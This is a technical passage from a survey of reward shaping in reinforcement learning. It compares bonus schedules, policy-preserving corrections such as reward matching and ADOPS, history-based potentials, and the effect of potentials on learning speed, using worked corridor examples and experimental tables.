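Similar schedules are now used in training language models to reason. *ICPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on GRPO, the standard algorithm mentioned earlier. The true reward comes mostly from a rule that checks the final answer. *ICPO* adds a bonus that is larger for responses to which the model assigns lower probability, so that the model learns more from correct answers it rarely gives.

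They compared four schedules for the weight of this bonus, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family. The scores are average accuracies on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones:

| Weight of the bonus | General | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (GRPO) | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Constant | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Falls linearly | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Rises, then stays high | 56.4 | 50.6 |
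| Rises, then falls linearly | 57.2 | 51.9 |

The best schedule raises the weight over the first 40% of training and then lowers it. Wang and colleagues argue that unlikely responses are mostly noise at the start, become worth learning from as the model improves, and are mostly noise again by the end. They conclude that reducing the weight is essential. The table supports starting low at least as strongly, since a weight that rises and stays high did slightly better than one that only falls.

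The differences are small. In mathematics, 2.2 of the 2.4 points between the constant weight and the best schedule come from AIME24, a benchmark of only 30 competition problems.

The fade may also matter less for safety here than in the corridor, because the method caps each response's bonus in proportion to its checked reward. A wrong answer in the right format has a checked reward of 0.1, while a correct answer has at least 0.9. No wrong answer can score higher than a correct one under any schedule unless the designer sets the cap at more than eight times the checked reward. The bonus can still change which correct answers the model comes to prefer.

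## Corrections that make an arbitrary bonus policy-preserving

A correction keeps the bonus F throughout training and adds a second term, F₂, that cancels F's effect on which policy is best, so the agent trains on R + F + F₂. Fading also restores the intended optimum, but only by removing the bonus, even if the agent still has a lot left to explore. With a correction, F can be almost anything, including a novelty bonus that depends on the agent's whole history, which no designer could write down as a potential over states.

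### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

The simplest correction lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last move. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, call this potential-based intrinsic motivation. If the moves of an episode run from 0 to N − 1, the agent receives F_t on every move except the last, and on the last move it receives

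−[F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−2) F_(N−2)] / γ^(N−1).

The division is needed because a reward on the last move counts for only γ^(N−1) as much as one on the first.

Suppose an agent in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.3 each time it enters B, and it makes two laps between A and B before walking to the goal. It takes seven moves and collects the bonus on the first, third and fifth. Discounted to the start, the three bonuses are worth 0.3 + 0.243 + 0.197 = 0.740. The reward on the last move is weighted by 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the correction subtracts 0.740 / 0.531 = 1.392 from it, and entering the goal gives 1 − 1.392 = −0.392. The whole episode is then worth 0.531, equal to its true return. Walking straight to the goal also keeps its true return, 0.81.

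Although reaching the goal gives a reward of −0.392, the agent does worse by waiting, because the deduction at the goal grows. If the agent steps back from C into B and enters the goal two moves later, the deduction rises to 2.089, and the detour is worth 0.3 + 0.81 × (1 − 2.089) = −0.582. Entering immediately is better by 0.19, the same margin as under the true reward.

This correction works at every point in an episode because the bonuses still to come and the final deduction always add up to minus the deduction already accumulated, whatever the agent does next. It is a potential-based reward whose potential is minus the bonus still to come, although the designer never has to calculate that potential. The correction requires that no bonus depend on later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not, because it depends partly on future actions. Episodes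 must also end, since an agent that could loop forever would never have its bonuses deducted.

An agent may still fail to find the optimal policy even when a correction preserves it. For example, a Q-learner with a single table entry for entering the goal may record −0.392 after the episode above and then avoid the goal. The *normalized* version of Forbes, Gupta and colleagues' method addresses this kind of problem by first subtracting the average bonus from each bonus. The final correction that cancels the earlier bonuses is then about zero on average, so the agent is less likely to learn that places near the end of an episode are bad.

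The repayment can also become enormous. If the corridor agent loops between A and B until it reaches a limit of 100 moves, it collects 50 bonuses of 0.3, or 15 in total. The last move has a weight of 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.00003, so repaying the bonuses' discounted value there takes about 53,500. A discount factor closer to 1 only delays the problem. At γ = 0.99, dividing by γ^(N−1) multiplies the repayment by about 600 in an episode of 640 moves and by more than 10¹⁹ in one of 4,500.

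### Repaying after a fixed delay

An obvious remedy is to collect the repayment sooner. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allow any repayment schedule, an approach they call generalized reward matching:

F'_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i

Here m(t, i) is the fraction of the bonus from move i that the correction subtracts from the reward on move t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the correction cannot subtract any of a bonus before the agent receives it. If these conditions hold and bonuses do not depend on later actions, the set of optimal policies does not change.

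The simplest schedule repays each bonus D moves later, or on the last move if that comes first:

F'_t = F_t − F_(t−D) / γ^D

With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the correction subtracts only about 1.11 times each bonus, however long the episode lasts. Setting D = 0 cancels every bonus immediately, while a D longer than the episode delays the subtraction until the episode ends. In the corridor with D = 1, the agent receives 0.3 for entering B and loses 0.333 on its next move. An ordinary potential with Φ(B) = 1/3 and zero elsewhere produces the same rewards.

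An agent that could foresee every subtraction would ignore the bonus, so the bonus helps only while the agent fails to connect the two. A short delay between them makes the connection easy to learn, but a long delay can keep the agent pursuing bonuses after they have stopped being useful.

Both effects appear in an experiment on DoorKey 8×8, the task with a key and a locked door. The agent received a bonus of 0.025/n on its nth visit to a place within an episode. At γ = 0.995, an agent about to enter the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one move, so waiting increases its return until its fourth visit to the same place.

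| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Moves per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 moves | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 moves, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 move | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
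| Repaid after 1 move, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Every corrected reward in the table has the same optimal policies, yet the results range from near-optimal performance to complete failure. The normalized end-of-episode version learned quickly, but its agents took about 14 more moves than necessary. The paper reports the spread across 16 parallel workers rather than across repeated training runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

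In an easier task, walking along a cliff to a goal, agents did not need a bonus. Only the agents with no bonus and those with a one-move delay consistently learned the shortest route.

Forbes and colleagues also prove that reward matching covers exactly the potential-based rewards that satisfy their condition for preserving the optimum. It therefore cancels even some harmless bonuses, such as a copy of the true reward.

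### Correcting only the bonuses that do harm

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would change whether an action looks better or worse than the agent's current policy.

Let V_R and Q_R be the values of the current policy under the true reward, and V_F its value under the corrected bonus. For an action a that leads from s to s', ADOPS calculates

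Ω = [V_R(s) + V_F(s)] − [Q_R(s, a) + F + γV_F(s')].

The first bracket is what the current policy earns from s, bonuses included. The second is what the agent earns if it takes a first and then follows its policy. The correction is

F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε) if Q_R(s, a) < V_R(s),
F₂ = max(0, Ω) otherwise,

where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse than the current policy by the true reward, the first line lowers its bonus until the action is also worse with the bonus included. If the action is at least as good, the second line raises its bonus, where necessary, until it is at least as good with the bonus included.

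For a corridor agent that already walks straight to the goal, ADOPS leaves the 0.3 bonus for stepping from A into B unchanged, because that is the right move. Under the true reward, stepping back from C into B is worth 0.81 and entering the goal is worth 1. Stepping back also earns the 0.3 bonus, so Ω = 1 − (0.81 + 0.3) = −0.11. ADOPS cuts the bonus for this step to just under 0.19, the threshold at which looping becomes worthwhile. It also adds a penalty of slightly more than 0.099 for stepping from B back to A, because the agent could then collect the A-to-B bonus again.

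ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. The proof has two steps:

1. Substituting F₂ into the agent's values shows that an action is at least as good as the current policy under the corrected reward exactly when it is at least as good under the true reward.
2. If a policy is not optimal for R, changing its action in some single state would improve its true return. By step 1, the new action is no worse than the old policy under the corrected reward, while after the change the old action is strictly worse than the new policy. The proof calls such a policy *unstable* and assumes that the learner never settles on one.

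So the learner can settle only on policies that are optimal for R.

### Two weak premises

ADOPS's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about stable policies. Suppose the corridor agent loops between B and C. Its policy never reaches the goal, so V_R is 0 in both cells. Stepping back from C is no worse than the current policy under the true reward, so it keeps its full bonus, and looping is worth 1.58. Entering the goal is better under the true reward, but ADOPS raises its value only to 1.58, so the two actions tie.

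A learner that sometimes enters the goal will break the tie, because the value of stepping back then falls below the policy's average. The greedy Q-learner that never explores keeps its current policy. A method that compares whole policies by their total shaped reward would choose the loop, which earns 1.58, over walking to the goal, which earns 1.11, because ADOPS does not correct the actions that a deterministic policy already takes in a deterministic environment. The guarantee therefore depends on the learner comparing individual actions and continuing to try alternatives.

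The other weak premise is that the agent's value estimates are accurate. When ADOPS cuts a bonus, it can leave the right action ahead by as little as ε, which was 10⁻⁷ in the Atari experiments. If the agent estimates the true value of stepping back from C as 0.80 instead of 0.81, ADOPS leaves a bonus of just under 0.20. Stepping back is then worth about 1.01, more than entering the goal. End-of-episode repayment keeps the original margin of 0.19, although its large repayments may make that margin harder to learn.

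Early estimates can be much further off when rewards are sparse. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it may estimate every true value as zero. No action then looks worse than the current policy, so ADOPS cuts no bonuses. The paper extends its argument to approximate values by assuming that the estimates converge with bounded error, but it doesn't calculate how much true return the agent could lose from a given error.

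### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared these corrections on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely score without an exploration bonus. Every agent used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and received the random network distillation bonus. Here, explicit shaping reduced the bonus's weight linearly to zero by halfway through training. Because value estimates are poor at first, one ADOPS variant phased in the correction by multiplying F₂ by a weight that rose from 0 to 1 over training. Another also halved the initial bonus.

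| Method | Runs | Compared with the raw bonus | Compared with explicit shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 20 | – | Higher, p = 0.059 |
| Repaid at the end | 1 | Never scored | Lower |
| Repaid at the end, normalized | 1 | Never scored | Lower |
| Repaid after 1 move | 10 | Lower, p = 0.031 | Not reported |
| Repaid after 1 move, normalized | 10 | Lower, p = 0.009 | Not reported |
| Explicit shaping | 20 | Lower, p = 0.059 | – |
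| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, p not reported | Higher, p = 0.000044 |
| ADOPS, phased in | 20 | Higher, p = 0.038 | Higher, p = 0.0000024 |
| ADOPS, phased in, half bonus | 20 | Higher, p not reported | Higher, p = 0.000064 |

The two versions of reward matching did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). If they were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 37% of the time.

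End-of-episode repayment failed because the repayments became too large, as the formula suggests. With episodes of up to 4,500 moves and a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus, the researchers observed repayments of around 10¹⁹. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still. The researchers ran each version only once, but the arithmetic makes this failure convincing. A one-move delay avoided the huge repayments, and short delays had done best in single test runs, but reward matching still scored below the raw bonus.

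Explicit shaping did well at first, but as the bonus approached zero, the agent's score fell quickly and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus. Some of the early success may be due to a smaller bonus, since the ADOPS variant that started with half the bonus also learned faster.

The evidence that ADOPS beats the raw bonus is modest. With three ADOPS variants, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.017. The best variant also applied the full correction only at the end of training. Halfway through, the same rule would cut the corridor's bonus for stepping back from C only slightly, from 0.3 to about 0.245, and looping would still be worthwhile. The variant's success is therefore weak evidence about training on a policy-preserving reward throughout. Higher scores also don't show that any agent found an optimal policy for the game.

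### Potentials over the agent's whole history

Repaying every bonus within an episode has a further drawback. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that what an agent learns in one episode remains useful in the next, so it seems wrong to cancel all the credit for learning it. They define a potential φ over the agent's entire history h, meaning everything it has observed, done and earned since training began:

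F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

For example, φ could be the number of different places the agent has visited so far.

They analyze this reward in a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, which treats learning as a decision problem. The state contains the agent's history as well as the physical state, and a policy is an entire learning algorithm. The best algorithm has the highest average true return across environments drawn from a known distribution, including the return it earns while learning.

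Because the history is part of the state, the telescoping argument applies. The added reward changes every algorithm's lifetime return by the same amount, −φ(h₀), so the best algorithm remains best. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form makes the wrong algorithm best in at least one problem.

The researchers tested this by training a neural network to play two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The network had ten pulls and was not told which machine was which. They rewarded it according to how often it had pulled whichever machine paid out first. The network learned faster and still reached the optimal strategy when this count was used as a potential. But when the count was used directly as a reward, the network learned to stay with the first machine that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

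Preserving the best learning algorithm does not always preserve the best policy for the agent's actual environment. In one of the paper's examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides reliable food. A nearby bush has better food 10% of the time, but checking it uses energy. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, then under the best learning algorithm it never checks the bush, so it misses the better policy whenever the bush has food.

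The guarantee is weaker when a policy is evaluated by its return over one episode, as in ordinary training, because the value of φ at the end of the episode remains in the return and the agent can influence it. As with the vanishing rewards above, a bounded φ that never falls during training preserves the optimal policy only approximately and in the limit, and the theorem does not specify how long this takes. Bahrpeyma therefore classifies the result for learning algorithms as exact preservation and this one as only eventual approximation.

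The requirement that φ never falls excludes some natural choices. If φ is the agent's latest prediction error, it rises whenever the agent watches a noisy screen and falls when the agent looks away. The agent can therefore gain by ending every episode in front of the screen. Lidayan and colleagues suggest using the best accuracy that the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching the screen cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely.

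The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose φ is minus the agent's remaining uncertainty, and has settled at −2 because further experience can't reduce that uncertainty. Every move in the corridor then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Looping forever is worth 2, while walking to the goal is worth 0.542 + 0.81 = 1.352, so the best policy is never to finish. The paper's remedy is to give the agent all the remaining terms at once when an episode ends early. The agent then collects the same 2 whether it loops or finishes, so reaching the goal is again better by 0.81.

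In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to leave a valley, the choice of potential made a large difference. The researchers compared three rewards based on the car's distance from the lowest point, with ten runs each. When they rewarded distance directly, agents avoided the goal to keep collecting the reward. Using distance as an ordinary state potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car loses potential whenever it rolls back. The third reward used the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential. This potential does not fall when the car rolls back, and agents trained with it learned to reach the goal sooner.

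## How much learning speed the potential-based restriction costs

An outer loop that searches only over potentials cannot make the wrong policy optimal, but it searches far fewer rewards. The resulting loss of learning speed depends mainly on the learner. It is small for a tabular Q-learner, but for a policy-gradient learner, or a planner that samples possible futures, the restriction can remove most of the benefit of optimizing the reward.

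### What the best potential can do

If Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[ R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the *advantage* of the action, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent that always picks the action with the highest average immediate reward therefore acts optimally. The size of the advantage is the true return lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. The corridor's penalties of 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19 for moving back are examples.

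When outcomes are random, the agent has to average the shaped rewards from each action. If the door into G opens only one time in twenty, V* at C is 0.345. Pushing the door gives a shaped reward of 0.655 when it opens and −0.034 when it sticks, which averages to zero. Stepping back always gives −0.066.

Finding V* means solving the task, but an approximation may be good enough. Suppose Φ differs from V* by at most ε in every state. The error at s affects all actions in s equally, so only errors at the next states matter. The one-step agent still chooses correctly if 2γε is smaller than the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. In the corridor, this allows an error of up to 0.045, or 5.6% of the value at A. At γ = 0.99, it allows only about 0.5%. A planner that looks n steps ahead can tolerate larger errors because 2γⁿε replaces 2γε in the condition.

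### What no potential can change

A potential-based reward lowers the return from s by Φ(s), whatever the agent does first. Therefore

Q_{R+F}(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − Φ(s),

and the difference between any two actions in a state stays the same. At B in the corridor, moving forward is worth 0.9 and moving back 0.729. With Φ(B) = 0.9, these become 0 and −0.171, and with Φ(B) = 5 they become −4.1 and −4.271. The *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is 0.171 in every case. The harmless bonus of 0.1 for entering B, by contrast, narrows the gap at B to 0.081 and widens the gap at A from 0.081 to 0.091.

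A potential can thus bring forward the moment when the agent sees the difference between two actions, but it cannot make that difference larger. This matters most for policy-gradient methods, which move the policy's parameters θ in the direction that most increases average return. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s₀), which does not depend on θ, so

∇_θ J_{R+F}(θ) = ∇_θ J_R(θ).

With exact gradients, no potential affects learning. The method of Zheng, Oh and Singh adjusts a learned reward according to how that reward changes the next policy-gradient step, so it would have no basis for adjustment if it could use only potentials. Its bonus for entering B made the corridor agent leave A sooner, which no potential could do here. Real agents estimate gradients from samples and often count rewards only a limited number of steps ahead, so a potential can still help them by reducing noise or by reflecting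 rewards beyond that limit.

Something similar holds for ε-greedy exploration, whose difficulty Dann and colleagues measure by the *myopic exploration gap*, α. They compare the learner's current policy with a better one and divide the improvement in true return by √c, where c is the largest factor by which either policy makes some move more often than the exploring agent does. The gap α is the largest such ratio over all better policies, and the number of episodes the learner spends on a bad policy grows as 1/α². When values are stored in a table, a potential changes neither the improvement nor the frequencies, so α stays the same. But their learner refits its values from scratch after every episode. A potential can make a large difference for a learner that starts from a table of initial values and updates it gradually.

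### Potentials as initial values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora 2011, first published in 2003) compares two Q-learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on top of the true reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the true reward. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount at every update, because the second learner's initial values contribute the same γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection depend only on differences between action values, so the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities.

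This explains why the greedy Q-learner got stuck when the potential at A was 1. It behaved like a learner whose table started with a value of 1 at A, higher than any policy can achieve there, and 0 everywhere else.

The equivalence requires a fixed potential and a table of values. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that it fails when the potential changes during training. Wiewiora did not settle whether it holds for continuous states, and suggested that shaping might still be useful there because the designer can choose a potential more detailed than the learner's representation.

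The right initial values can avoid exponential learning time in deterministic goal-reaching tasks, just as Koenig and Simmons's penalty on every action does. Values that start too high work because an action's estimated value falls when the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to other actions. A potential can therefore reduce learning time in the same way.

### Three rewards in a 60-state chain

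In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start from a target policy and directly optimize rewards to make it both optimal and fast to learn. In a small grid world with a goal and lava, they generated about ten million random reward functions. About 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and Q-learning was much faster with some of these than with others.

The *subjective discount* predicted learning speed well. It is the lowest discount factor γ̃ for which the target policy is optimal at every discount from γ̃ up to the real γ. If it is low, the agent does not need to look far ahead to see which action is best.

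For any chosen γ̃, they find a reward with a linear program:

1. Choose a reward between −1 and 1 for each type of state.
2. Require the target action in every state to beat every other action by at least δ, at both γ and γ̃.
3. Make δ as large as possible.

This is a linear program because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. Sowerby and colleagues then look for a low γ̃ at which δ is still at least 0.01. In the grid world, a reward designed this way led to 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the textbook reward.

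They also tested a chain of 60 states with the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end and can move either way. The table adds a formula for the value of a state n moves from the goal:

| Reward | At the goal | Elsewhere | Value | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.95ⁿ | 0.0024 | None with δ ≥ 0.01 |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 20 × 0.95ⁿ − 20 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
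| Combination | 1 | −1 | 21 × 0.95ⁿ − 20 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The linear program chose the combination. The step penalty and the combination both led to faster learning than the goal reward, and Sowerby and colleagues link this to the larger action gaps those two rewards produce.

But the formulas in the fourth column show that these are all the same reward up to a scale factor and a constant potential. The step penalty is the goal reward multiplied by 20, plus shaping from a potential that is 20 in every state and falls to zero when the episode ends. Each ordinary move then gives 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and reaching the goal gives 20 − 20 = 0. A factor of 21 with the same potential gives the combination.

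The reported gaps follow directly. The smallest gap is at the left end, where trying to move left wastes one step:

0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.0024.

Multiplying by 20 gives 0.0485, and multiplying by 21 gives 0.0509. The constant potential contributes nothing to either.

The scale factors cannot explain the faster learning, at least for an ε-greedy Q-learner that starts from zeros. Multiplying all its rewards by 20 multiplies every value in its Q-table by 20 and leaves its choices unchanged. The constant potential must therefore be responsible, and Wiewiora's result shows that it works like a change in initial values. Once the scale is divided out, learning from the step penalty is equivalent to learning from the goal reward with a table that starts at 1. For the combination, the equivalent table starts at 20/21, or about 0.952. No state before the goal has a true value above 0.95, so both tables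 start out optimistic. With the plain goal reward, the table starts at zero and the agent moves at random until it first reaches the goal.

Sowerby and colleagues also tried rewards that a constant potential cannot reproduce. Placing a subgoal every three states, each with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, led to slower learning than the combination. Rewards that rose towards the goal worked better. Giving every state its own reward lowered the subjective discount to 0.2128, but another dense reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse.

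The study considers only rewards that depend on the current state, so its experiments do not show that dense rewards beat potentials. A potential that varies along the chain gives different rewards for moving left and right from the same state, so it falls outside that set. By the study's own criterion, the best potential would do better than the dense rewards. With Φ = V*, the target policy is optimal even at a discount of zero. A reward based only on the current state cannot achieve this, because every action is then equally good. The shaped rewards can be multiplied by about 10.8 before any reaches −1, and this scaling makes the smallest action gap 0.026, well above the required 0.01.

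That potential requires much the same knowledge as the linear program does, about how the environment works and what the agent should do in it. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) calls the linear program impractical for this reason. Its alternative requires the designer only to sort states into tiers of desirability. A low subjective discount also may not be the right goal, since learning in the grid world was fastest at an intermediate value.

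### A constant shift that should not matter

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can determine whether an agent learns within its training budget, even though the constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged and adds no information about which states are better.

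Suppose every entry in a Q-learner's table starts at Q₀. When the agent first tries an action, its estimate rises if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. Ideally, estimates should rise for moves that increase the potential and fall for the rest. If the environment gives a reward r for each ordinary move, Müller and Kudenko shift the shaped rewards by

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

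which they do by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential.

Even the ideal potential depends on this match. In a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*, a Q-learner whose table started at −1 or 1 did not converge in 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly, but performance took much longer to settle, because optimal actions also had a value of 0 and so tied with untried ones. Starting slightly below zero fixed this. (The paper prints the value as 0.01, but its reasoning requires −0.01.)

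With a potential based on distance to the goal and a reward only at the goal, agents converged within 250,000 steps only when the shift in the potential matched the initial values. With a reward of −1 per move, the matching shift was less reliable, and runs converged either quickly or not at all. At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, this shift subtracts 20 from the potential. The potential returns to zero when an episode ends, so the agent gets an extra 20 for ending it anywhere, even if time runs out before it reaches the goal. Some agents kept returning to places where time had run out instead of finding the goal.

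A neural network's initial values are hard to set, and its estimates for unvisited states can change as it is trained on other states. Müller and Kudenko used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and averaged ten runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, where each move gives a reward of −1, only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task. The shift of 1 worked best, as the formula suggests. In Cart Pole, where each move gives a reward of 1, shifts of zero or below performed better than training without shaping, while every positive shift kept performance close to zero.

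Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalize progress. At γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.5 to one of 0.504 gets 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5 ≈ −0.001. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with potentials that grow exponentially as the agent approaches the goal. V* grows the same way in the corridor, by a factor of 1/γ with each step.

A learned potential can therefore do badly just because its constant or scale does not suit the learner. Researchers who compare potentials with unrestricted rewards should tune the constant and scale, or they may mistake poor tuning for an effect of the restriction.

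### Regret with an approximate value function

How much can rough knowledge of V* speed up learning, in theory? Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, assume that the designer has an approximation Ṽ that satisfies

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state, for some factor β. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They use Ṽ to scale this bonus, which still shrinks with experience, and they cap the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

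The cap lets the learner ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the corridor continues to the left of A, and the first extra cell, D, has a true value of 0.729. Moving from A to D is then worth at most 0.9 times the cap at D. This is less than the 0.81 available from moving forward whenever the cap is below 0.9, so the cap can be up to 23% too high and the learner will still stop going to D after a few visits. It then never has to explore the cells beyond D, however many there are.

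The main term in their bound on regret grows as

H · βṼ_max · √(S_remain · A · T),

where H is the length of an episode, T the number of episodes, A the number of actions, and Ṽ_max the largest value of Ṽ. S_remain counts only the states that the cap cannot rule out. The bound for ordinary UCBVI has all the states in place of S_remain and H² in place of HβṼ_max. The other terms grow only logarithmically with T, although they can be large if the cap rules out bad actions by a small margin.

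The learner still converges to the intended optimum, because its estimates stay at or above the true values and its bonus fades. In maze simulations, shaping helped most when the agent started between a branch that led to the goal and one that did not. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Capping the values usually contributed more than scaling the bonus. A second algorithm could learn β during training with little loss, unless β was large.

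This is good evidence that approximate values can greatly reduce exploration without changing the optimal policy. But Gupta and colleagues do not add a potential to the reward, so their bound does not apply to potential-based shaping.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) modifies Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning with exploration bonuses. It requires the potential to be at least V*, the optimal value, and at most H, the number of steps in an episode. For actions that the potential helps rule out, the regret bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶. For other actions, it matches the known bound for Q-UCB. The method also scales the bonus by the largest potential and caps the values, so the improvement may not come from the potential alone.

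Li and colleagues derive their potentials from recordings of other agents, which can mislead the learner. In one grid world, a demonstrator could feel the wind and crossed a risky path beside lava only when the air was still. The learner could not feel the wind, so potentials estimated naively from the recordings drew it towards that path and slowed learning. Li and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on V*, assuming the best possible outcome for any action the demonstrators did not try. This sped up learning in the harder grids, but in the simplest one all the shaped learners did about equally well.

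### Where unrestricted rewards are still faster

Potentials may not help an agent whose model of its environment is wrong. For example, the foraging bird could see the worm only when standing on it. Potentials over what the bird sees cancel in its faulty model, as they do in the real environment, so they would not change its plans. The recency bonus, by contrast, made it search the corridors.

Exploration is another problem, because a fixed potential over states cannot depend on what the agent has already tried. In tabular learning, it acts only as a set of initial values, which experience gradually overwrites. Potentials over the whole history avoid this limit, but putting a novelty bonus into potential-based form can still hurt. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents that lost each bonus one move after receiving it scored lower than agents that kept it. The bonus was a standard one, not tuned by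 an outer loop, so this result is weak evidence about how learned potentials would compare with learned unrestricted rewards.

A direct comparison does exist for planning agents. In 2011, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared the two kinds of reward using the same optimizer and the same number of steps. A *leaf-evaluation heuristic* L estimates how good a state is, and a planner that looks H steps ahead adds it at the end of each possible future. Chess programs do this when they score a position instead of playing the game out. Using L as a potential has the same effect on planning, because the intermediate terms cancel:

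return with potential L = (H-step true return + γ^H L(s_H)) − L(s₀).

Neither method can distinguish two routes of equal length between the same two states if their true rewards are equal. An unrestricted reward can, for example by penalizing a state along one of them. Whether this helps depends on the planner's errors:

- A planner that considers every possible outcome up to depth H makes errors only by ignoring what comes later. Setting L = V* corrects these completely, so an unrestricted reward has no advantage.
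- *Sparse Sampling* considers only a few randomly chosen outcomes of each action. Its estimates are noisy at every depth, and they tend to be too high because it keeps picking the largest of several noisy numbers.
- *UCT* simulates whole sequences of moves and gradually concentrates on the better ones. Its averages still include the bad moves from its early simulations.

L enters only at the end of the plan, so it cannot do much about errors that arise earlier.

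The first tests used random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. The unrestricted reward had a separate value for every combination of state, action and next state, while the potential had one value per state. When agents used Sparse Sampling and their moves failed 20% of the time, the unrestricted rewards outperformed the learned potentials at every depth tested. They brought agents close to optimal behaviour within about 120,000 steps. Results were similar with UCT in mazes where moves never failed, so random outcomes don't explain the difference.

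In the UCT experiment, a potential tuned by the true return also did better than V* at a depth of 5, so V* may not be the best potential for an imperfect planner. An outer loop that searches over potentials can therefore fit them to a particular learner, much as it does with unrestricted rewards, without changing the optimal policy.

In the mazes, the unrestricted rewards had many more parameters, which might explain some of their advantage. Sorg controlled for this in the board game Othello by giving both kinds of reward the same 64 features, one for each square. One version rewarded the agent with a score for the position after each move, and the other used that score as a potential. Each agent used UCT with 100 simulations per move and trained for about 50,000 games against a fixed opponent that looked equally far ahead.

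When the agents looked 2 moves ahead, the unrestricted reward was no better than the potentials. At 16 moves, agents using the unrestricted reward won clearly more games than agents using the potentials, including one learned from a million games of self-play. At 32 moves, the best unrestricted reward and the best potential found at any point in training did not differ significantly. Sorg suggests that 100 simulations were too few for such long sequences, so the estimates were too biased for either kind of reward to correct.

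## Whether scoring by true return protects the intended behaviour

An unrestricted reward can make the wrong policy optimal, but the outer loop can reject it by scoring each reward on the true return of the agents trained with it. A reward that sends agents in circles should score badly and drop out. This check is sound for the training budget the outer loop uses, but it doesn't test longer training, and any mistake in the true reward will also distort the scores.

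### What the maximum guarantees

Let S_T(F) be the average score of a given learner after training on R + F in a given environment for budget T. If the candidates include F = 0, the true reward alone, and the search finds the exact maximum F*, then

S_T(F*) ≥ S_T(0).

This holds for rewards of any form. In the corridor, the greedy Q-learner reaches the optimal return of 0.81 after about three successful episodes when it trains on the true reward alone. With the 0.3 bonus its return averages about 0.10, and with a potential of 1 at A it ends at 0. An outer loop choosing among these three at a budget of 100 episodes would keep the true reward alone (F = 0). It would reject the potential as well as the bonus, even though the potential preserves the optimal policy. Anchoring can therefore detect a kind of failure that preservation theorems cannot.

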